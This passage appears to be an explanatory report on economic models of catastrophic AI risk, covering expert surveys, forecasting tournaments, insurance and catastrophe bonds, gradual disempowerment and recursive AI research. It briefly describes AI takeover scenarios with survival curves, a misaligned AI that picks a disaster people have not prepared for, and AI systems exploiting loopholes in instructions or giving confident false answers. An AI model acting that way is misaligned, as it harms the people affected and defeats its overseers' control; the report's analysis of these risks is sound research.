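When there is no record of past losses, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The panel of 272 people from 37 countries went through three rounds between September and November 2025.

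The study covers 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. They considered two futures, one in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks ("business as usual") and one in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

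| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the panel's average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

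### Why the answers don't fit a growth model

The hazard in Jones's first growth model is the chance that everyone dies, which the panel's 21.5% does not measure. Using that figure as the hazard, spread over five years, would give about 4.8% a year, nearly three times the level at which the model's planner refuses to start the AI.

Suppose instead that a catastrophe kills a million of the world's eight billion people, chosen at random. If the catastrophe has a 21.5% chance of happening, each person has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of dying in it, compared with more than 1 in 5 for an equally likely extinction. Putting the survey's figure directly into Jones's model would therefore overstate the danger to each person by a factor of 8,000.

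Losses that meet the study's definition vary widely. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A 21.5% chance over five years means an expected loss of $4.3 billion a year at the financial threshold and $430 billion a year at the threshold for deaths. Both figures are minimums, because the category has no upper limit. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

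The 24 percentages can't be added up either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, that chance would be no higher than the largest of the 24 percentages, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If competition led a developer to release a dangerous model too early and terrorists then used it, the same disaster could count in three categories.

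The fall from 21.5% to 12% between the two futures also doesn't measure how effective safety spending is, because it isn't tied to a budget. Jones's spending model therefore still lacks that evidence. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that naming a budget would influence the answers. Different experts probably had different policies in mind.

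### Who answers, and what they have read

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, and probably more likely to finish a long survey about them. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% average. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are too worried or too relaxed.

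The panel's averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. In a hypothetical panel where 80 experts say 2% and 20 say 90%, the average is 19.6%, but the median is 2%. The average is the right figure for a planner who trusts every expert equally, but in a case like this one it depends almost entirely on the minority who gave high estimates.

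A large panel cancels out individual mistakes only if its members make different ones. If the errors of each pair of experts have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is about as accurate as two independent experts, by the formula used for the hundred firms in the previous section.

Experts who have read the same papers, and by the third round the same comments, may well share errors. But discussion can also clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only some of the panel knew. When the experts' answers converge, it is hard to tell whether they have learned something or merely conformed.

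### The tournament of 2022

Researchers can also reward experts for accuracy, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to Longterm Wiki, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median expert gave 3%, and their views barely converged.

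These figures are mainly of historical interest, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, they come to about 0.005% and 0.04% a year, far below the 1% that Jones invented for his first model. But the forecasts include futures in which nobody builds a dangerous system, while Jones's hazard applies only when the AI is running. An expert who puts the overall risk at 3%, and the chance that anyone builds such a system at 50%, must put the risk at 6% if somebody does.

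The tournament's forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35%, are also far lower than the panel's. But a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people in the tournament and only one million in the panel, so the two groups may disagree much less than they appear to.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them shorter-term, have resolved. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

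Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for preferring the experts' 3%. Both had been too optimistic about green technology. The institute also found no correlation between how accurate people had been on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending past trends.

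### What scoring can test

A scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving high probabilities to what happens. It works well for rain because a forecaster soon collects hundreds of results. Extinction forecasts are hard to score because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and survival would provide little evidence about whose forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. The ratio is 1.027, so survival to 2100 should shift anyone's odds between the two groups by less than 3%. Moving the odds from even to 20 to 1 would take about 112 independent results of this kind.

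The MIT panel's forecasts will be easier to test, because the probabilities are larger and the period ends in 2030. If the 18 catastrophes are independent, the forecasts imply at most a 15% chance that none of them happens, so five years without one would be fairly strong evidence that the panel was too worried. That chance could be as high as 78% if the catastrophes could only happen together, and the same outcome would then be weak evidence. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused a given loss, and whether damage to democracy counted as civilisation-scale.

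*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which can score experts' estimates without knowing whether the loss occurred. Experts give their own answer and also predict how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the panel predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put a risk above 5%, and the panel expected only 15% to do so, that answer scores well. The method gives experts a reason to be honest even when they think their opinion is unusual, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

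### Writing the disaster first

An expert who estimates the probability of a catastrophe must first imagine it, and two experts may imagine different ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having different people do the imagining and the estimating. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster and sends it to insurance underwriters who had no part in writing it. The underwriters estimate how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also keep updating their estimates for disasters that have already happened. The agency combines both sets of estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on another story.

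The method divides possible disasters into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. If O stands for observed and I for imagined, the agency's estimate of the yearly loss is

λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I.

The third group is missing because nobody can quantify it. When someone writes a scenario describing a disaster from this group, that disaster moves to the second group.

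An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might still notice a share π of the imagined disasters, and so misses (1 − π)λ_I ξ_I in expected annual losses. Suppose AI failures already cost $0.5 billion a year and the only imagined disaster has a 2% chance each year of costing $100 billion. The full estimate is $2.5 billion a year. If π is a quarter, the analyst estimates $1 billion and misses $1.5 billion. The agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the next one is likely to be worth more, through better estimates and ideas for prevention, than it costs to write and price.

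This comparison favours the method because it treats the underwriters' estimate as the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors, but in their basic case the errors average zero. If underwriters overestimated the imagined loss tenfold, at $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the agency would be wrong by $18 billion, while an analyst who ignored the disaster would be wrong by only $2 billion. In this example, using an estimate produces a smaller error than ignoring the disaster only if the estimate is less than twice the true loss.

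Carpenter and colleagues expect the separation of roles to limit such exaggeration, since underwriters have no reason to defend a frightening story they didn't write. That is plausible, but their model assumes, without data, that underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme.

### A test on terrorism

The US Treasury already estimates losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Each year it sends insurers a scenario and asks what they would lose, as *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes. One scenario involved a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Total estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.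 Participation is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

This is good evidence that insurers can price a disaster they have never seen. But the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so the exercise tests their estimates of severity, not frequency. For AI catastrophe, frequency is probably harder to estimate than severity.

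A more detailed scenario makes the size of a loss easier to estimate but its frequency harder to estimate. An insurer can estimate its loss from a bomb on a particular Atlanta street corner because it knows which nearby buildings it covers and which way the wind is blowing. But the chance of a bomb on that corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. To get a useful frequency, underwriters would have to consider all similar attacks, and then they would no longer have a specific location from which to estimate the loss.

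*Dark Speculation* includes a hypothetical case for AI but no loss estimate. In it, a terrorist uses an AI system to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. If all of them died, the loss would be $50 billion at $10 million per life. This would fall below the MIT study's thresholds for both deaths and financial losses. The largest AI disasters might cross borders and trigger other disasters, and insurers have less experience with such events.

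The basic model also assumes that disasters arrive independently and at a constant rate, but one successful attack may teach others how to repeat it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system that knew which scenarios people had prepared for might choose a different one. Publishing the scenarios could also give ideas to terrorists, so it may be wise to keep some of them secret.

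### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers cover some losses from AI, mostly where claims are small enough to pay and common enough to learn from, but they are also limiting this coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists eight things insurers would need in order to cover AI agents at scale, including incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards and ways to monitor customers. It treats weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI as a separate class of risk, for which it suggests options such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

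An insurer that charged the expected loss of $2 billion a year to cover a $100 billion disaster would need 50 years without a claim to save enough to pay for one. For terrorism, the US government solves this problem by paying most of the losses above a certain level, then recovering some or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums.

Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers directly and make the cover compulsory. Each developer would pay a fee based on how much risk surveyed experts, including the developers themselves, think it creates. Because developers pay in advance, the fee could discourage them from risking losses larger than a court could collect afterwards. But the fee's accuracy depends on the survey's. If experts' estimates for the $100 billion disaster ran from 0.2% to 20% a year, the fee could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $20 billion, and developers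 would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure.

### AI risk bonds

Catastrophe bonds move extreme losses from insurers to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that an AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happened before the bond ended, some or all of the money would go towards the losses; otherwise, the investors would get it back.

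The interest rate on a catastrophe bond reflects how risky investors think it is. Suppose safe assets pay 4% a year and a disaster would wipe out the investment. To match the safe return on average, investors would need about 4.2% if the chance of disaster is 0.2% a year, 6.1% if it is 2%, and 30% if it is 20%. Real investors would want more, because an AI disaster might also reduce the value of their shares in technology companies. Existing catastrophe bonds mostly cover natural disasters, whose risk investors can estimate from long records. Investors in an AI bond would have no such records, so its price would only reflect their opinions.

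Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, design bonds for today's AI systems and leave extinction aside. The bonds would pay out when a system departs from its stated goals or safety rules and causes harm, for example by exploiting a loophole in its instructions or by repeatedly giving confident but false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would define what counts as a payout event for its own bond before selling it, and accredited auditors would measure the system's behaviour.

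Papyshev and colleagues argue that investors would demand more interest if a bond's definitions were too narrow, too lenient or too vague. This makes sense for vague definitions, because investors would fear an expensive dispute. Narrow definitions seem to have the opposite effect. Investors lose money only when the bond pays out, so they should accept less interest for a bond that will hardly ever pay. If a regulator made the bonds compulsory, developers could meet the requirement cheaply with a definition that covers almost nothing. The regulator would have to check the definitions on behalf of possible victims, who take no part in the sale.

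Other designs would tie payment to court awards, a direct measurement, or an index of total losses. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article points out that each still needs a rule for deciding which damage AI caused. An earthquake bond can use a seismometer reading, but if a criminal uses a chatbot to help write an email that fools a bank clerk, it is much less clear how much of the loss to attribute to AI.

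### Single-number estimates of doom

Some critics reject "p(doom)" altogether because the evidence is weak. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that people should examine the actual routes to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind figures that only seem precise. It also draws on past environmental fears to argue that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that useful precautions are more readily available than either side admits.

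The essay also objects to using extinction as the standard. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The same study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay questions the assumption that an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

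The criticism of false precision is largely right. No historical record supports either the 0.38% or the 3% from the tournament, and nobody could determine within a lifetime which is more accurate by scoring the forecasts. But anyone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard relies on a probability, stated or not. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and would prevent the $100 billion disaster is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1% a year. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it doubts that the safeguard works or has a better use for the money.

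Comparing estimates with a threshold also shows when the exact number matters. If estimates run from 0.2% to 20%, they fall on both sides of the 1% threshold, and the government needs better evidence or has to decide which estimates to trust. If the safeguard costs only $100 million, the threshold drops to 0.1% and every estimate is above it, so people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can still agree to buy the safeguard.

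Studying the routes to disaster still requires numerical estimates, and their errors can multiply. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it. The combined chance is 2.7%. If each step's probability could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the combined chance could be anywhere from 0.3% to 22%. But splitting the problem up lets researchers test some of the steps. AISI's trials on simulated networks, for instance, provide evidence on whether a model can break into a network that nobody is actively defending, but not on whether it could get past active defenders or whether anyone will use it to cause a disaster.

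## What the standard frameworks leave out

Some weaknesses in these models would remain even with exact measurements of every parameter. Most of the models treat a disaster as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Most also take as given things that AI would itself change, such as the pace of research or the value of winning a race.

### Harm that builds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a hostile AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock brings it down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which the smaller harms include manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.

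In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over economies and governments without a final shock. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and cooperation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP. A government that depends on their taxes has reason to educate them and keep them content, while governments funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in the same position as the oil-funded ones. Firms and officials who kept people in charge would lose ground to rivals who handed decisions to AI.

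Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay well off, and may get richer every year, but less and less of the economy responds to their choices. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic needs. A growth model that measures welfare only by consumption would show relative disempowerment as pure gain.

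A single hazard rate can't represent a gradual loss of people's influence over their own institutions. Suppose that influence falls by 3% a year, leaving 30% after 40 years. A 3% yearly hazard of losing all influence at once gives the same average loss, because the chance of escaping it for 40 years is also 30%. But people who escape the sudden loss still have all their influence in year 40 and can shut the AI down. With the gradual decline, everyone has lost most of their influence by then, and if people need at least half their original influence to reverse course, they can do so only for about the first 23 years.

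In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. But such years offer little reassurance about a slow decline, because they also occur while one is under way.

Growiec and Prettner come closest to a model that covers both catastrophic and systemic risk. They describe five ways in which a world run by AI could turn out badly for people, each with its own survival curve.

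| What goes wrong | Chance that humanity is still alive |
|---|---|
| The AI places no value on people | Drops to zero at once |
| Its goal omits something people need, such as fresh water | Stays at 100% until the AI has the technology to do without it, then drops to zero |
| Its goal includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug | Drops to zero when the AI produces it |
| Growth has dangerous side effects that the AI ignores | Falls gradually, and faster as consumption rises |
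| The AI stops working | Depends on how much people can rebuild without it |

They place gradual disempowerment in the fourth row. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)) in the simplest case, where g is the growth rate and ε is how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If ε is 0.001, that lifespan is about 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%.

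Even in this version, survivors enjoy the full value of their rising consumption until they die out, so losing influence doesn't reduce their welfare. Growiec and Prettner accept that people might give up decisions voluntarily to stay competitive, but in their equations the takeover happens all at once, at time zero. To represent gradual disempowerment, a modeller would have to track influence separately from consumption, give it a value of its own, and include a point beyond which people can't regain it.

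### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit each describe a society that moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In both accounts, feedback only makes the harm worse, whereas earlier technologies also provoked resistance and political conflict.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people who lose political influence then lose more economic influence or win some back. Nobody has measured these effects, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose reduces their political influence by 0.8 points. Each lost point of political influence then reduces their economic influence by another 0.5 points, because companies can more easily win laws that favour automation. Each trip round this loop adds a further loss 0.4 times the size of the previous one, so an initial loss of 10 points grows to 10/(1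 − 0.4), or about 17. If voters instead respond to each lost point of political influence by winning back 0.5 points of economic influence, perhaps through limits on automation, the loss shrinks to 10/(1 + 0.4), or about 7.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect resistance to be difficult. A country that restricts AI may fall behind countries that don't. Redistribution may only move the problem elsewhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people being unable to afford to survive. A guaranteed income from the state would prevent that last step. But citizens who live on government payments and no longer fund the government through their taxes have less influence over it.

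That argument seems too strong as a general rule. Retired people keep their votes and pensions although few do paid work, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Institutions can evidently outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But neither example is a full test, because in both cases people still did the work and staffed the police and the army.

The title of Jedlička's paper refers to a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Including public reactions in the models would therefore add some worse outcomes as well as some better ones.

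### Several catastrophes at once

Governments usually judge a safety project on its own and fund it if the benefit exceeds the cost. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that this rule can fail when a society faces several large catastrophes, because paying to avert one changes the value of averting the others.

In their basic model, each catastrophe destroys part of consumption when it strikes, and averting it costs a fixed share of consumption forever. Let w be the share people would give up to avert one catastrophe if they could do nothing about the others. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the benefit of averting it is

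B = 1/(1 − w) − 1.

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, but the shares people would pay don't.

Suppose people would pay 20% of consumption to avert either of two catastrophes alone, and averting each costs 18%. Both projects pass the usual test. Each has a benefit of 0.25, so averting both has a benefit of 0.5, for which people would pay 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, rather than 40%. After averting the first, they would pay only 1 − 1.25/1.5, or 16.7% of their remaining consumption, to avert the second. That is less than the 18% it costs, so they should avert only one. The second project loses value because people can already expect to be richer without the first catastrophe, and extra protection is worth less to richer people.

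Extinction reverses the effect, because escaping one fatal threat does little good if another is about to kill you. Suppose two threats each carry a 1% yearly hazard of extinction and the discount rate is 1%. A constant benefit of 1 a year is then worth 1/0.03, or about 33. Removing one threat raises this to 50 and removing the other raises it to 100, so the second removal adds three times as much as the first.

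A government can't set its budget by valuing each AI risk separately and adding up the results, partly because the threats may share causes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, warned in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (published by the Australian Treasury) that AI could help people engineer a pandemic. Spending on better AI safeguards would then also reduce the risk of a pandemic. Jones's model includes only AI risk, so adding other threats could raise or lower the budget it recommends.

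### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth models usually fix the speed at which AI improves, which poorly describes a technology that can help with its own development. How much that help speeds up progress depends on how quickly further progress gets harder.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their ability takes 12 months. They then do twice as much research a month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are, so in this model ability becomes infinite within four years. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress continues but slows down. The dividing line is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes 12 months.

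No real process reaches infinity, and the loop may slow long before physics limits it. If a tenth of the work still depends on people or on experiments that need scarce chips, research can speed up at most tenfold, however good the systems are at the rest. Growiec and Prettner report that, for the economy as a whole, fully automating either production or research is enough to remove the limit set by slow human decisions.

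Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that AI can already do one part of safety research cheaply, but it doesn't show how much harder each further doubling becomes. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by Leigh, the median respondent gave even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster less than five years after machines reached human level.

The research loop also affects the hazard rate, because it could speed up both the development of dangerous systems and the safety research meant to control them. The chance of disaster then depends partly on whether capabilities research or safety research is easier to automate, which a model with a fixed growth rate and a fixed hazard rate leaves out.

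### When small accidents prompt action

Governments and companies may also change course after something goes wrong. Many models leave this out, although it can alter the long-run risk considerably.

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, or 33% over 40 years. Smaller accidents happen at a rate of 20% a year, and the first one leads to rules that halve the yearly risk of disaster. The 40-year risk then falls to about 20%. Now suppose developers prevent nine tenths of the small accidents without making the disaster itself any less likely. The rules come much later, if at all, and the 40-year risk rises to 28%. Preventing small accidents still spares their victims, and it would also reduce the risk of disaster if both had the same causes.

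The example depends on a strong and lasting response. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company may stop for weeks after an accident, but that is very different from permanently halving the hazard. Growiec and Prettner discuss models in which people spend more on safety as they notice the danger rising. If an AI takes over and locks in its goals before anyone notices, people never make that correction, and extinction eventually becomes certain.

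### Models that are rarely joined

Economists have built separate models of growth, racing, adoption and contagion, and each kind takes as given something that another kind could explain. Growiec and Prettner's formula for the chance of doom shows where the connections might go:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

p₁ is the chance that AI able to replace all human labour arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. p₄ is the chance that, if they don't conflict at first, they do later and nobody can correct them. If all four probabilities are one half, the chance of doom is 19%.

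The formula treats each probability as a separate number, but competition could raise several of them together. Growiec and Prettner mention that the race leaves little time for safety research, yet their formula does not include this link. If competition raised both p₂ and p₃ from 50% to 70%, the chance of doom would rise to 30%.

A race model also needs a value for the prize, which depends on how fast profits grow. Tan's players want to lead once AGI is worth $18.5 billion, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above $152.8 billion. If a safe AGI would earn $5 billion in its first year and investors discount future profits at 10%, it is worth $50 billion with no profit growth, $100 billion with 5% annual growth, and $250 billion with 8%. Both players race at an expected loss in the first two cases, while deployment has a positive expected value in the third. Tan's model doesn't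 include the growth rate, so it can't determine which case applies.

Rules on adoption also change the value of the prize. With 5% growth, a rule that keeps customers from using AGI for five years cuts that value from $100 billion to $78 billion. The players would still race, and bringing the value down to $18.5 billion would take a delay of about 34 years. Adoption models treat such a rule as a way to learn about harm, and race models usually leave it out, so neither shows how little the rule would discourage racing.

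Two policies that each look sensible in one economic model can also conflict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer developers can mean a safer race. But the hundred firms in the earlier example need several independent AI models to choose from to avoid failing together. Choosing the number of developers requires an economic model that includes both the race and the shared faults.

### What GDP doesn't count

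In his lecture, Leigh raises a related problem with GDP, which governments use to judge progress. GDP measures what an economy produces, but not changes in the chance that the economy will continue to exist. A country that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has, in his words, made "a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest".

If a country's GDP and its annual risk of catastrophe both double, the net effect on welfare depends on the initial risk. In Jones's utility function with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5. With a discount rate of 2% and a hazard that rises from 1% to 2% a year, the value of the future falls from 6/0.03, or 200, to 6.5/0.04, or 162.5, which leaves the country 19% worse off. If the hazard rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the country is 3% better off. It is worse off whenever the starting hazard exceeds about 0.18%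 a year.

Leigh suggests treating institutions, monitoring systems and safeguards that lower the risk of collapse as "survival capital", which a country can invest in as it invests in roads or schools. The idea is a useful reminder that such spending has a return. But estimating that return requires knowing how much each safeguard lowers the risk, and all the safety-spending models lack that number.

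GDP can miss the growth of AI as well as its dangers. Clark, in *Import AI 459*, describes a study by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. They estimate that US AI output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. Most of this growth doesn't appear in GDP because the price of a given level of AI ability falls almost as fast as output rises. If output grows 27-fold while the price falls by 93%, revenue less than doubles. The estimate is rough because it depends on how the economists adjust for quality. It also can't be used as the growth rate in Jones's model, which measures how fast people's consumption rises.

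### Why economists came late

Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, blame the profession's preference for "hard" methods, meaning precise mathematics and data that can prove cause and effect. Large datasets mostly begin in the 1980s or 1990s, so economists who study AI tend to look at earlier automation and its effect on jobs. Leading economics journals don't accept Delphi surveys, the method behind the MIT panel's forecasts, as scientific evidence. Young economists need to publish in five top journals to advance, and a speculative project that combines theory, forecasts and recent evidence is a bad way to do so. Noy and Noy expect such projects to struggle, including a forecast of AI progress that accounts for how developers and governments respond to one another. That forecast would be a large part of the missing joint model.

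Noy and Noy consider other explanations for the neglect. Most economists may never have heard the case for caring about the far future, or they may follow the interests of governments and funders. Noy and Noy respond to the point about funders that most economists would choose a paper in a top journal over a large research grant, which is plausible but is their own impression. They also cite a survey in which most economists wanted more interdisciplinary and risky research. This suggests that the profession's norms are unpopular, but it doesn't show that they caused the neglect.

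Leigh's explanation is similar. Economists' usual tools work best for small changes and for risks that have a price, and extinction is neither.

In 2022, Noy and Noy wrote that work on transformative AI had not reached the leading journals. Two years later, *American Economic Review: Insights* published Jones's *The AI Dilemma*. But Jones's paper is a short piece of theory, the kind of work Noy and Noy think the profession already does well. They trace the profession's strength in long-run questions to Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of how much a nation should save. They think the hardest projects to publish are those that deal with particular institutions and messy evidence.

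Governments have to make decisions about AI before the data arrive. An economist might reasonably refuse to model an economy that doesn't exist yet, since no data can show that the model is wrong. But when little evidence exists, even weak evidence can change a sensible person's mind, and building a formal model at least requires people to state their assumptions.

### The case for small models

Combining growth, racing, adoption, contagion and public reactions in one large model might be worse than modeling them separately, because readers would struggle to find the assumption that most affects the results.

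For comparison, in William Nordhaus's early climate model, warming of ΔT degrees costs a share of output equal to 0.00236 × ΔT². Anybody can work out from this formula that six degrees of warming would cost only 8.5% of output, a figure that many climate scientists would find hard to believe. Noy and Noy call the coefficient mysterious and treat the formula as an example of what is wrong with hard economics. But if hundreds of equations had produced the same 8.5%, critics would have had much more trouble tracing the figure to its source.

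The AI risk model in Jones's draft has so few parts that readers can find its mismatch between ten years of safety spending and one year of lost consumption. They can also change γ from 1 to 2 and see that the acceptable risk falls sharply.

A model can be easy to check and still be wrong. Nordhaus's formula was simple, yet it understated the danger for years. A small model can also mislead by leaving out the most important factor. A sensible compromise is to join two small models at a time, for example by using a growth model to set the value of the prize in a race model. If the answer changes, economists can see which connection changed it and which missing pieces are worth adding next.

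## Data that developers, deployers and researchers would have to supply

Joining two models does little good if both still use invented numbers. Companies could replace some of those numbers quickly because they already keep the records. Replacing others would require experiments that nobody has run. As Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) points out, only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. Deployers, the firms that use AI in their own business, know what they let it do and what it has cost them.

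| Model input | Role in the models | Who could measure it | What exists now | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing power for speed and for safety | Sets how fast capability and safety advance | Developers, with auditors | Computing figures from Anthropic for one week; little on staff | Weak: one company, its own definitions |
| Effect of safety work on failure rates | Shows how much risk a budget removes | Developers and outside researchers | Laboratory tests on known faults | Fair for those faults; nothing for catastrophes |
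| Lead over rivals | Sets what a developer loses by slowing down | Outside testers; developers for unreleased models | Test scores and outside estimates of chip use | Fair for released models, poor for the rest |
| Agents' permissions | Limits the damage from one failure | Deployers | Surveys with broad categories | Weak |
| Reliance on shared suppliers | Sets how many firms fail together | Deployers and financial regulators | Surveys; some large contracts | Fair for who uses whom, poor for how much depends on it |
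| Amount of use | Turns incident counts into rates | Developers and deployers | Company usage studies; adoption surveys | Good inside one company, hard to compare |
| Incidents and near misses | Sets how often things go wrong | Developers, deployers and regulators | News-based databases; one company's monitoring counts | Weak: unknown share missing |
| Losses | Sets the cost of each failure | Insurers, deployers and courts | Scattered claims and court cases | Poor, especially for large losses |
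| Growth due to AI | Sets the benefit of going ahead | Statistical agencies | Experimental estimates | Rough |
| Chance of catastrophe | Sets the hazard rate | Nobody directly | Expert elicitation | Untested |

### Who works on what

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Several would also be useful in the risk models, including the number of researchers on each team, the division of computing power among activities, and computing's share of research spending. Companies could easily report the spending share because they already do the accounting. The division of computing power is more sensitive because it would show rivals what a company is working on.

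In September 2026, Anthropic released some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, and that the share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself.

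In Gan's race model, safety gets about 9% of the computing power used for research. Anthropic's actual share is lower, but the gap may mean little, partly because the company counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also warns that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. A team that spends a month reading agents' records may use hardly any computing power, so developers would need to report staff numbers as well as computing power.

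One week is also a short sample. If safety normally uses 6 units of computing power and capability research uses 94, a large training run that raises the 94 to 200 cuts safety's share from 6% to about 3%, even though the amount of safety work is unchanged.

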